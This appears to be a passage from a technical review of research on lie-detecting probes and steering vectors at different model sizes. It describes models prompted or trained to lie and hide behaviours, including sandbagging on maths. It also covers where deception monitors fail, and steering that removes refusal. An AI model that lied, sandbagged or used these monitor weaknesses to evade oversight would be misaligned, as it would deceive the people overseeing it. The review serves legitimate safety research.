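A deception probe predicts whether a model believes its own answer to be false. This is closer to what a safety team would want to monitor than the output of a truth probe, which classifies statements supplied by a researcher. Much of this work builds on a probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. Later studies compared several models, and most found that larger or more capable ones are easier to probe. But detectors that don't use a model's internal activations also improve, and in one case a trend with size disappeared when the researcher varied the probe's training examples.

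### Four lie detectors on 31 models

The widest comparison is *Did you lie?*, by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, which covers 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They count an answer as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. They asked each model trivia questions, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that pushed it either to be honest or to lie. They wrote 64 prompts of each kind, covering motives such as pressure and role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a small model's ignorance should matter less here than it did for truth probes.

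Two of the four detectors read activations. The Apollo probe is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The statements are cut off five words before the end, so the two classes differ mostly in the instruction. To score an answer, the probe averages over the answer's tokens. The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe uses a follow-up question about whether the model lied in its last message, and reads the activation at the token where the model replies yes or no.

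The other two detectors use only the model's outputs. The unrelated-questions classifier follows the answer with 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each, and uses those 50 numbers to classify the answer. The chain-of-thought judge is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the answer and any reasoning the tested model wrote beforehand, but not the system prompt.

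All four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The Spearman correlation between balanced accuracy and a capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. Based on the published scores for individual models, the judge, which sees only text, had the highest correlation, at 0.71. The two activation probes had correlations a little above 0.5, and the unrelated-questions classifier had the lowest, at 0.41.

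This pattern weakens the case that more capable models represent deception more linearly. More linear activations wouldn't help a judge that reads text, so its improvement must have another cause, which could also be helping the probes. More capable models may lie more reliably when told to, which would leave fewer wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues point out that some prompts, particularly those involving role-play, may cause a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Its answer would then not be a lie by their definition, and a perfect detector would be marked wrong for not flagging it.

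The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and the two Gemma 3 models, which rank near the bottom of the index and answer without first reasoning in writing. Some of the judge's correlation with capability therefore reflects the difference between older models and reasoning models.

Wider activations can't explain everything either. The unrelated-questions classifier has 50 inputs whatever the size of the model, and it still improved.

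The activation probes may not measure linear decodability. For each model, Cooney and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the layer and the type of classifier, which could be logistic regression, difference in means, or a small neural network. If the neural network was chosen for some models and not others, the trend mixes results from different kinds of probe. Separate scores for linear and nonlinear probes on each model would have shown the gap between them.

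### Capability and parameter count

The trend also follows capability rather than parameter count, and larger models within a family are not always more capable. The table gives balanced accuracy for three families. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-122B are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo | DYL | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | .79 | .76 | .81 | .94 |
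| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | .83 | .82 | .78 | .96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | .91 | .77 | .93 | .96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | .95 | .68 | .94 | .98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | .64 | .68 | .74 | .85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | .74 | .69 | .76 | .87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | .87 | .80 | .76 | .92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | .74 | .76 | .78 | .92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | .89 | .82 | .81 | .92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | .95 | .93 | .76 | .97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42 | .86 | .92 | .89 | .98 |

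In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improves steadily with size, while the DYL probe does worst on the largest model, so whether detection improves with size depends on the probe. In Qwen3, the Apollo probe peaks at 14 billion parameters and then falls by 13 points at 32 billion. It scores 15 points higher on the newer Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Differences in training evidently matter a great deal, as they did for truth directions in models of equal size.

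Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) related probe performance to parameter count. Across 12 models, AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81. A straight-line fit on size therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation between models (0.81² ≈ 0.66). They also found that the deception direction rotates from layer to layer. The representation can still be perfectly linear at every layer, but a probe fitted at one layer will work less well at another, so the choice of layer matters, as it did for truth probes.

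Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a strictly linear probe on an even wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They fitted logistic regression at the middle layer of five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. In their main tests, every model read the same answers, written in advance by people or other models, so differences in how well the models lie couldn't affect the results. AUROC tended to rise with size, especially for Llama, but it was above 0.98 even for the smallest models, which left little room for improvement.

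Changing the probe's training data made a much bigger difference. At a threshold that catches 90% of lies, the ordinary probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of the same honest answers for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. The probe that flagged 14% was trained on simple factual statements of the kind Marks and Tegmark used.

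Results for small models vary widely with the task. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments that the models had generated. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on versions of the larger models trained to reason. The lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues used contradict information in the prompt, so a small model can detect the conflict without outside knowledge. A deceptive argument may take more knowledge to detect, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may write honest and deceptive arguments that barely differ. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) likewise found that every type of probe they tried scored far lower on the smallest model in each family.

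Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry information about deception. They repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what remained. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. By this count, the larger models spread deception over more directions, even though a linear probe detects it more accurately in them. But wider activations can hold more redundant copies of the same signal, so the count may partly reflect width. The higher count also isn't evidence of curvature, since linear probes found all of these directions.

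### Models trained to lie

All the scaling results in *Did you lie?* come from models instructed to lie. A safety team would worry more about a model that had learned to lie in training. Cooney, Africa and Irving therefore built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately given an unwanted trait so that researchers can study it. Each has a hidden behaviour that it acknowledges in its written reasoning and denies in its answers. One kind treats every user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another underperforms on maths questions, but only when they are in English.

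To create the model organisms, the researchers gave an ordinary model a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected and lightly edited its responses, and trained the model on them without the prompt. They checked that the beliefs extended beyond the training examples, for instance with translations in which the speaker's gender changes the grammar. The organisms with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

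The researchers retrained the detectors for each organism, so a mismatch between its activations and the original model's can't explain the results. The table shows median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
| DYL | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

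The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC fell only to 0.75. The two differ because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A probe that flags almost nothing has a balanced accuracy near 0.5 even if it usually ranks lies above honest answers. The direction therefore still helped distinguish lies from honest answers, although the threshold was nearly useless. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original result was also sensitive to the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in the released code that set it, the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

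As a control, Cooney, Africa and Irving gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt behind the gender organisms. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 in balanced accuracy and 0.68 in AUROC on this prompted model, so training is not the only cause of the drop. The probe fails on this kind of lie whether the model learned it in training or was instructed to tell it. The DYL probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training did cause its decline on the trained organisms.

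The judge performed best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

All 13 organisms come from two closely related models with 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't measure how detection of trained lying changes with model size. Cooney, Africa and Irving warn that the relationship between capability and detection could be qualitatively different for trained lying than for prompted lying. Probes might score better on prompted lies in more capable models only because those models represent the instruction to lie more clearly, and a model trained to lie receives no such instruction.

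### A trend that disappeared

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that a scaling trend can come from the probe's training data. Kumar tested four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt asks for either honest or intentionally false answers to factual questions. Linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size.

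Kumar then changed the style of the text. The eight styles included pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm, according to Papernotes' summary of the study, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The same probes performed worse as the models grew, averaging 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. If this pattern holds for frontier models, the probes would be less useful for monitoring them.

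The decline came from the probes' training data, not from the larger model's representation. Kumar retrained the probes on the original data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. They averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model, so the larger model no longer did worse. The 27B model already contained a direction that works across styles, but the original training data was too narrow for the probe to learn it.

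It is unclear why the narrow probe did so much worse on the larger model. A larger model may represent more properties of a text in an easily readable form, including its style and the wording of the instruction. If those properties correlate with the label in the training data, the probe can fit the data in more ways without detecting deception. The choice of layer may also matter. The best layer on the original data was the 33rd of 34 in the 4B model and the 27th of 62 in the 27B model. If Kumar ran the style tests at those layers, the tests compared a late layer in one model with a middle layer in the other. Kumar also did the retraining only at these two sizes, so it is unknown whether the 1B and 12B models would fit the same pattern.

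The near-perfect scores on the original data are weak evidence of how the models represent deception at any of the four sizes. Papernotes reports that 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected actual lies perfectly but could not distinguish these correct answers from honest ones would rank them above honest answers only half the time. Its AUROC would be 1 minus half their share, or between about 0.80 and 0.86. The real probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have been detecting the instruction to lie, or something that accompanies it, rather than the lie itself.

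### Why one direction captured so little

Kumar also tested whether deception is represented along a single direction by training a linear classifier on only the first few principal components of the activations. With one component, AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80. The table gives the results by model size, with the full linear probe and a small neural network for comparison.

| Input to the classifier | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
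|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | .609 | .661 | .804 | .672 |
| 3 components | .816 | .963 | .845 | .819 |
| 5 components | .908 | .981 | .938 | .990 |
| 10 components | .977 | .994 | .984 | .997 |
| 50 components | .999 | .997 | .994 | .999 |
| All activations, linear | .999 | .998 | .999 | 1.000 |
| All activations, neural network | 1.000 | .999 | .998 | .999 |

Kumar concludes that deception is a signal distributed over many weak features rather than a single linear direction. The results support the claim that the signal is distributed better than the claim that it is not a single direction. Any linear probe projects the activations onto one direction, so a single direction is enough to achieve the full probe's score of 0.998 or more. The one-component result shows that this direction is not the one along which the data vary most.

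A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose lying shifts the activations by one standard deviation along each of ten perpendicular axes, with normally distributed noise. When two normal distributions of equal width have means d standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. One axis alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Shifts along k axes combine into a distance of √k along their diagonal, so AUROC rises to 0.89 with three axes, 0.94 with five and 0.99 with ten. Kumar's values rise in much the same way. The representation in this example is still perfectly linear, because the diagonal is a single direction.

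A probe that combines many weak signals is less robust because it depends on all of them continuing to occur together, and a change of style can disturb some of them. A steering vector along the largest component would also leave out most of the signals the probe uses.

None of the rows shows a steady trend with size. The score with one component is highest at 12B, while the score with five is higher at 4B than at 12B. The neural network scores 0.001 higher than the full linear probe in the two smaller models and 0.001 lower in the two larger ones, but every score is so close to 1 that this gap provides little evidence about the geometry.

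### Accuracy and consistency

As models grow, a probe can become more accurate on the dataset it was trained on without becoming more consistent across datasets. An independent test measured both in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo Research's datasets, which cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Llama-3.3-70B had written all the answers, and the smaller models only read them. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. When the probes were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, the mean across all 30 combinations of model, training set and test set was 0.468.

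Within the Llama family, AUROC on held-out role-play examples rose from 0.863 at 1B to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. The same kind of probe, trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, scored 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157. These scores are far below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank honest answers above deceptive ones, most strongly at 8B. No consistent deception direction appeared, so the rise in held-out AUROC does not show that deception becomes more linear with size.

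The reversal may be partly due to format, since the role-play data contain free dialogue and the sandbagging data contain multiple-choice answers. The score can also depend on choices unrelated to the model. In a follow-up on the 3B model, averaging activations over only the last four tokens of each answer, instead of all of them, raised the score from below chance (0.221) to above chance (0.577).

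Kumar also found poor transfer between kinds of deception, and tested whether the choice of layer explained it. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset lowered AUROC slightly, by 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B. Kumar attributes the poor transfer to the models representing different kinds of deception along different directions. That may be right, but the style experiment suggests that a shared direction could exist even if training on one dataset doesn't identify it. Training probes on several kinds of deception and testing them on another, at every model size, would help distinguish these explanations.

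Some evidence suggests that shared directions exist but that ordinary probe training gives them too little weight. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* splits activations into principal components, then uses a language model to read the examples at both extremes of each component and judge which components seem to represent deception in general. Probes limited to those components closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection of components on an insider-trading dataset and 25% on a sandbagging dataset. The components that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of their training data.

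The instructions used to produce the training examples also matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of detector performance to them. When Cooney, Africa and Irving gave the Apollo probe more varied training data, its median balanced accuracy across models barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81, but the ranking of the models changed. With the original data, the probe scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B. With the varied data, it scored 0.82 and 0.92. These models are the same size and from successive generations, so a study of whether newer models are easier to probe could reach either answer depending on the training data. The changes of 13 and 8 points are also as large as many of the differences between model sizes in their study.

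The same probe on the same model can score very differently depending on how it is tested. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested the DYL probe on Gemma 4 31B with the model playing various personas. The probe scored 1.000 on answers that the model generated itself, but 0.171 when the researchers supplied the answers under a shared persona. Cooney, Africa and Irving had measured a balanced accuracy of 0.68 for the same kind of probe on the same model. Failures like the 0.171 score were often more severe on the two Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, than on Llama. However, one probe that the researchers designed themselves scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both conditions.

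## Steering in models of different sizes

Steering vectors test whether a model uses a direction, which a probe can't show. Of two studies that applied them at several model sizes, one found that steering became weaker in larger LLaMA-2 models, and the other found that it became stronger in larger Pythia models. The studies cover different size ranges and kinds of behaviour, and other work shows that the choice of method can make a bigger difference than either study found between model sizes.

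### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied it to refusal. One of their examples is a request for help with stealing money, followed by two possible answers, (A) a refusal and (B) an offer of tips. They ran the model on the positive and negative version of each example and saved the residual stream at the last token, which can draw on all the text before it. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations for pair i at some layer, the steering vector for that layer is the difference-in-means direction, here averaged over N pairs:

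v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

Both halves of a pair contain the same request, so subtracting their activations largely cancels its topic. Averaging across pairs removes much of what is specific to any one pair. In a new run, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and runs the remaining layers as usual. A positive α should make refusal more likely, and a negative α should make it less likely.

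A probe can succeed where steering fails. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies refusal, such as the length of the request, and adding that direction won't make the model refuse. Later layers may also make no use of a direction that does track the concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested a refusal direction in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first three layers, the direction separated harmful from benign requests with 65–88% accuracy, but subtracting it did not make the model more willing to comply. At layer 13, the direction separated the requests perfectly, and subtracting it made the model give advice on shoplifting.

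Billa also reports that logistic-regression probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B on five factual tasks, although steering the early layers had no effect. This contrast is less impressive than it sounds because only 10 of the 433 prompts about sequences had the target answer, "November". If the probe was trained to identify those prompts, it could have scored 98% by always answering "not November".

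### Refusal in LLaMA-2

Ali and colleagues steered the chat versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They rescaled each vector to the average length of the individual differences, added it at every token position, and tried one layer at a time. Their score was the change in how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew, and they summarised this with the curve

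y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Value of the curve | Part above the floor of 0.081 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.208 | 0.127 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.081 | less than 0.001 |

Almost all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. The amount above the floor halves with every additional 1.65 billion parameters, so the curve is practically flat beyond 20 billion parameters.

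Ali and colleagues fitted the curve, which has three adjustable numbers (the floor, the height and the rate of decay), to three models. A curve of this form can pass exactly through any three falling values, as long as the fall per parameter is steeper between 7 and 13 billion parameters than between 13 and 70 billion. That leaves no data to test whether an exponential is the right shape, so the fit describes three measurements and does not establish a scaling law. The curve also exceeds 1 below about 2.3 billion parameters, and at 1 billion it gives 1.66, which would mean a change of 166 percentage points.

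The measurements still show a decline, but they cover only one behaviour in one model family. The search over layers probably doesn't explain the decline, since the 70B model has more layers to choose from and so more chances of a high maximum.

### One-word answers in Pythia

Billa tested many more concepts, grouped into 25 families that each have two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". The steering vector is the difference in means between prompts with the target answer and the rest. Billa added this vector on the prompts without the target answer and measured the change in the target word's probability, ΔP.

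The aim was to predict which vectors would work. The logit lens takes the model's final step, which normalises the last activation and maps it to token scores, and applies it to an earlier layer. Billa's measure of linear accessibility, A_lin, is the share of prompts on which the highest-scoring token at that layer is the correct answer:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts where the top token in W_U · Norm(h_ℓ) is correct.

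Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and W_U is the unembedding, the matrix that produces the token scores. The measure needs no training, and guessing would score close to zero because the vocabulary is large. The table shows results for the 23 families that Billa could test on Pythia. A family is "accessible" if A_lin exceeds 0.1 at some layer.

| Model | Mean peak A_lin | Accessible families | Mean ΔP | Correlation of A_lin with ΔP |
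|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | .055 | 5 | .011 | .42 |
| Pythia-410M | .075 | 6 | .038 | .71 |
| Pythia-1B | .087 | 7 | .022 | .68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .111 | 9 | .030 | .86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | .118 | 9 | .037 | .86 |

Billa calls the accessible families "steerable" and reports that their number rises from 5 to 9 while the mean effect grows about 3.4 times. But the count is based only on A_lin, not on whether any intervention succeeded. The growth in the mean effect depends entirely on the smallest model. The four larger models show no steady trend, and Pythia-410M has a slightly larger mean effect than Pythia-6.9B, which has 17 times as many parameters.

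A_lin rises steadily with model size, but it also depends heavily on whether the model answers correctly. On five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, it was between .47 and .95 for prompts the model answered correctly and between .00 and .17 for those it got wrong. Larger Pythia models may therefore score higher because they answer more prompts correctly.

Across concepts, A_lin predicts the largest steering effect well, with a Spearman correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, from Qwen-1.5B to Llama-8B. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both quantities are near zero. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models, based on 9 to 14 concepts each. A_lin also helps in choosing a layer. For four of five tasks, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin achieved over 99% of the best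 possible effect.

Successful steering is limited evidence of linearity because the step from a late activation to the token scores is already nearly linear. Adding v to a late activation adds roughly W_U v to the scores, so if that product favours the word "Paris", the model becomes more likely to write "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector at layer 22 of 26 turned "Big Ben is located in" into a sentence about the heart of Paris, while adding one at the middle layer had no effect. Steering did almost nothing for parity, which fits this explanation. Parity had an A_lin of .27, but its vector ranked the target word "odd" below 13,000th. A larger steering effect in a larger model may therefore mean that its vectors point more directly at the answer word, not that the model organises the concept more linearly.

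For the same reason, low A_lin is not evidence of a nonlinear representation. Billa compares it with the score of a small neural network trained to correct the activation before the unembedding, and attributes the difference to nonlinear encoding. For geography in Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was .28 and the network scored 1.00. But a concept could be encoded linearly, along a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. A lens with a learned linear correction raised the geography score at layer 22 from .26 to .70, so a large part of the missing information was linear.

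### Starting points and strengths

The Pythia models in one study stop at about the size where the LLaMA-2 models in the other start, so steering could in principle become stronger up to a few billion parameters and weaker beyond that. But in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues steered hundreds of concepts and found newer, larger models more steerable. Newer models also differ in their training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it makes a general decline above 7 billion parameters doubtful.

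The way Ali and colleagues scored success may have produced part of the decline they measured. The same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when the model starts out more certain. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2. A model that starts with log-odds of 2 goes from an 88% chance of refusing to 50%, a drop of 38 points, while a model that starts with log-odds of 5 goes from 99% to 95%, a drop of 4. If the larger chat models were more certain of their answers, they would look harder to steer even if the vector shifted their log-odds by the same amount.

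Chat training could create such a difference. Ali and colleagues found that at all three model sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. They suggest that training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room to increase it. The Pythia models Billa used had no chat training, and most of the concepts were plain facts. Steering both the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 on the same concepts would show how much of the disagreement chat training explains.

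Vector length also matters. As the strength α increases, steered answers at first don't express the concept, then express it, and eventually become incoherent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these stages with 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For vectors taken from a linear probe, the useful range of α on LLaMA-3.2-3B was more than 20 times lower than on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. A single α for all three would have made at least one look unsteerable. Ali and colleagues rescaled their vectors to the length of the differences between activations, but that length may be a smaller fraction of the whole activation in one model than in another.

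The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test of different steering strengths on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. It used an "owl" minus "hawk" vector to try to make the models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. In larger models, a narrower range of strengths produced the wrong answer without badly damaging performance on five coding questions, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Varying the strength is a better design than fixing it, but the main test used one question and a crude vector. The post's author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant pathways. In the comments, a developer of another steering method reported no clear limit on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

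### Layers and the choice of method

Ali and colleagues got the largest effects about 40% of the way through each model, whereas Billa's factual vectors worked only near the end. This would make sense if factual steering mostly raises the score of an answer word, while refusal depends on earlier processing. A study that steered only at the middle layer would have missed most of Billa's effects, whatever the size of the model.

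The best number of layers to steer may also change with model size. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered several layers at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering every layer they considered worked best. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering roughly half worked nearly as well. A smaller share of layers showed strong signs of the concept in the larger models. Steering one layer at a time, as Ali and colleagues did, may be a weaker intervention in a deeper model.

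Small changes in method can have far larger effects than the ones at issue between the two studies. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B and varied only which formatting token at the end of the prompt they took the activations from. Vectors from the token that opens the header of the model's turn worked for 75% of fears and 46% of personas, while vectors from the token that closes the header worked for 10% of fears and 63% of personas. Overall success rose from 49% with the closing token to 78% when the researchers picked, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction describing the concept. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95%.

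The model was the same throughout, so the 49% success rate reflects the method more than how Llama-3.1-8B represents these concepts. A method developed on small models could fail on large ones for similar reasons. This problem was milder in Marks and Tegmark's interventions on truth, where one way of finding the direction produced stronger effects at 70B and the other produced mostly weaker ones.

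### Later layers and self-correction

Ali and colleagues propose that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. A vector added at 40% of the depth has about 19 layers after it in a 32-layer model and 48 in an 80-layer model. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Testing it would require tracking how the added vector grows or shrinks through the remaining layers.

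McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that some models recover from steering while they write. They prompted five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant, using directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features. When prompted about probability and steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to describe standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of responses, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

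McKenzie and colleagues set the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Steering therefore did affect the 70B model at first, and the model recovered only afterwards. Some of the recovery was a reaction to the text it had already written, since an unsteered copy given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases. But the steered model's natural recoveries improved its answers 2.1 times as much as an on-topic opening of the same length did, so the text alone does not explain the effect.

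Size may not be the cause, since Gemma-2-27B also stayed below 1% and the researchers say they can't separate scale from architecture and training. Self-correction in the output text can't explain the decline in LLaMA-2 either, because a model that only picks answer (A) or (B) has no chance to restart. Any process that counteracts steering there would have to occur within a single pass through the layers. If such a process exists, a probe at the steered layer could become more accurate with size while steering at that layer became weaker.

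### When the examples disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered LLaMA-2-7B chat on 36 datasets about personality, ethics and risky behaviour. For each question, they measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

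Braun and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ in each dataset agreed in direction, using the cosine between each dᵢ and the steering vector v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along v.

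Some of the link between agreement and effect size is arithmetic. If every dᵢ has length 1, their average cosine with v is

(1/N) Σ dᵢ · v / |v| = |v|² / |v| = |v|.

When the average cosine is 0.2, the steering vector is only a fifth as long as the differences used to compute it. Most of the experiments added v without rescaling it, so low agreement would weaken steering just by shortening v. But agreement also predicted questions moving the wrong way, which length is less likely to explain. So agreement seems to partly reflect whether one direction fits the behaviour.

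In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the thesis behind this work, Braun (2025) attributes unreliable steering to a mismatch between a linear method and behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. We would also expect low agreement if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own linear direction. Sorting the examples by behaviour would solve the problem only in this second case. Good steering also doesn't require a unique direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats that performed about equally well, even though cosine similarities between the vectors were as low as 0.07.

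These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model. Measuring agreement at all three LLaMA-2 sizes would help explain the decline that Ali and colleagues found. If agreement on refusal fell as the models grew, a less coherent direction could be the cause. If it stayed the same or rose, the cause would more likely be the models' certainty or the layers after the intervention.

The choice of concepts can also affect such comparisons. Fan and colleagues found that surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were about half as steerable as discourse features, such as including a warning. The ranking of their three models also depended on the steering method. LLaMA-3.2-3B had the lowest success rate with difference-in-means vectors (16%, against 19% for Qwen3-1.7B), but Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest with probe vectors (11%, against 18% for LLaMA-3.2-3B).

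Results from one model family may not carry over to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. Two of these methods compress examples of a task, such as naming antonyms or capitals, into a vector that is meant to let the model do the task without seeing the examples. Across 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, performance varied widely with both family and size. Many models showed no improvement even when the researchers searched every layer for the best place to intervene.

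## Linear structure across training checkpoints

Comparisons between model sizes leave other differences uncontrolled, such as the training data and the width of the activations. Comparing saved checkpoints of a single model removes several of these differences. A probe has the same number of weights at every checkpoint, so extra dimensions can't explain a rise in decodability during training. Researchers can also take a direction from halfway through training, add it to the finished model's activations and see whether it still works. They can't add a direction from a 7B model to the activations of a 13B model, because the vectors have different numbers of entries.

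Later checkpoints may be easier to probe only because they have learned more facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by counting how often each fact had appeared in the training text up to each checkpoint.

### Factual relations as affine maps

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and let o be the activation at the last word and last layer, from which the model predicts its answer. Everything the model computes in between is a function, o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt, including a few solved examples. F runs through many nonlinear layers. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces it with an affine map:

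F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b.

Hernandez and colleagues developed this version of the method in 2024. They obtain W from derivatives. The Jacobian J of F is a matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. For one subject sᵢ, it gives an approximation that holds nearby:

F(s, c) ≈ F(sᵢ, cᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

To cover the whole relation, Merullo and colleagues average over eight subjects:

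W = (1/8) Σ Jᵢ and b = (1/8) Σ [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

If the relation is close to affine, the eight Jacobians are similar and their average also works for other musicians. If it is strongly curved, the Jacobians differ and their average may not fit any of them. The average tends to underestimate the slope, so the researchers multiply W by a constant they tune for each relation. Although W has millions of entries, it can't memorise arbitrary answers as a probe can, because it is computed from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to labels.

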